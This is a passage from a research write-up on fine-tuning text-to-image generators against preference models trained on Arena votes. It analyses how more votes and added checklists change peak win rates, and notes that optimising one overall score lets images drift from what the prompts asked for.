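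Averaging the LoRA adapters of the two generators gave the best result. Ban and colleagues attribute this to complementary strengths, and the different sets of losses support that explanation. Weaker steering may also contribute, because averaging can shorten the change to the weights. If two changes have the same length and a cosine of 0.5 between them, their average is only 87% as long. Scaling one adapter down to the length of the average would control for this.

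In the live votes on Arena, the first generator gained about 57 Elo points over the base model, and the averaged one gained 69. Each rating has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the votes don't establish that the repair and averaging improved on the first generator.

### Do larger preference models help?

A larger preference model might only delay the decline, so that training takes longer to reach the same best win rate. It might instead raise that win rate, which would usefully extend the trustworthy range because people would like the best version more than before. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, larger reward models led to higher peaks, which supports the second possibility.

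Ban and colleagues varied the number of votes behind their preference model and kept the two checklists in place. Gemini was again the judge.

| Votes | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The peak is clearly higher in the last row than in the first, so more votes did more than delay the decline. The returns shrink quickly, though, as the last 56-fold increase in votes added 3.5 points. At 20 seconds each, 5.6 million votes take about 31,000 hours. Few projects could pay for that, although Arena's users vote for free. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests only the effect of more data.

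When FLUX.2-dev was trained on the full preference model alone, without the checklists, its images continued to look at least as good as the base model's but included less and less of what the prompts requested. More votes of the same kind may not fix this, because in a single overall verdict, attractive lighting can make up for a missing object.

The extra range may also be too small for better generators. Ideogram 4 starts from a higher rating than FLUX.2-dev. After training on the same preference model with only a check on lettering, it won 26.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 28.5% of those judged by GPT-5.4. A strong base model already makes images that people like, so the predictor has to rank finer differences correctly to be useful. Hong and colleagues saw a milder version of this when HPS training helped a small generator but made a larger one's images less realistic.

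Larger preference models probably raise the peak, but these results give no evidence that they prevent the decline after it. A cleaner test would train one generator against several preference models with no checklists, save it often, and have people judge every version. If the peak became both later and higher as the models grew, the trustworthy range would be longer. If it only came later, the extra votes would have allowed more training steps without improving the pictures.

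Adding a different kind of evidence currently seems more useful than adding more votes. With the five-million-vote model, adding the check for requested content raised the win rate by 8 points under Gemini and 14 under GPT-5.4, a larger gain than using 56 times as many votes produced. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS likewise raised the realism ratings in Hong and colleagues' tests. But these checks also rely on a vision-language model, so the target the generator is optimised for includes that model's blind spots. People therefore need to audit the next generator afresh, including with questions that the checks don't cover.
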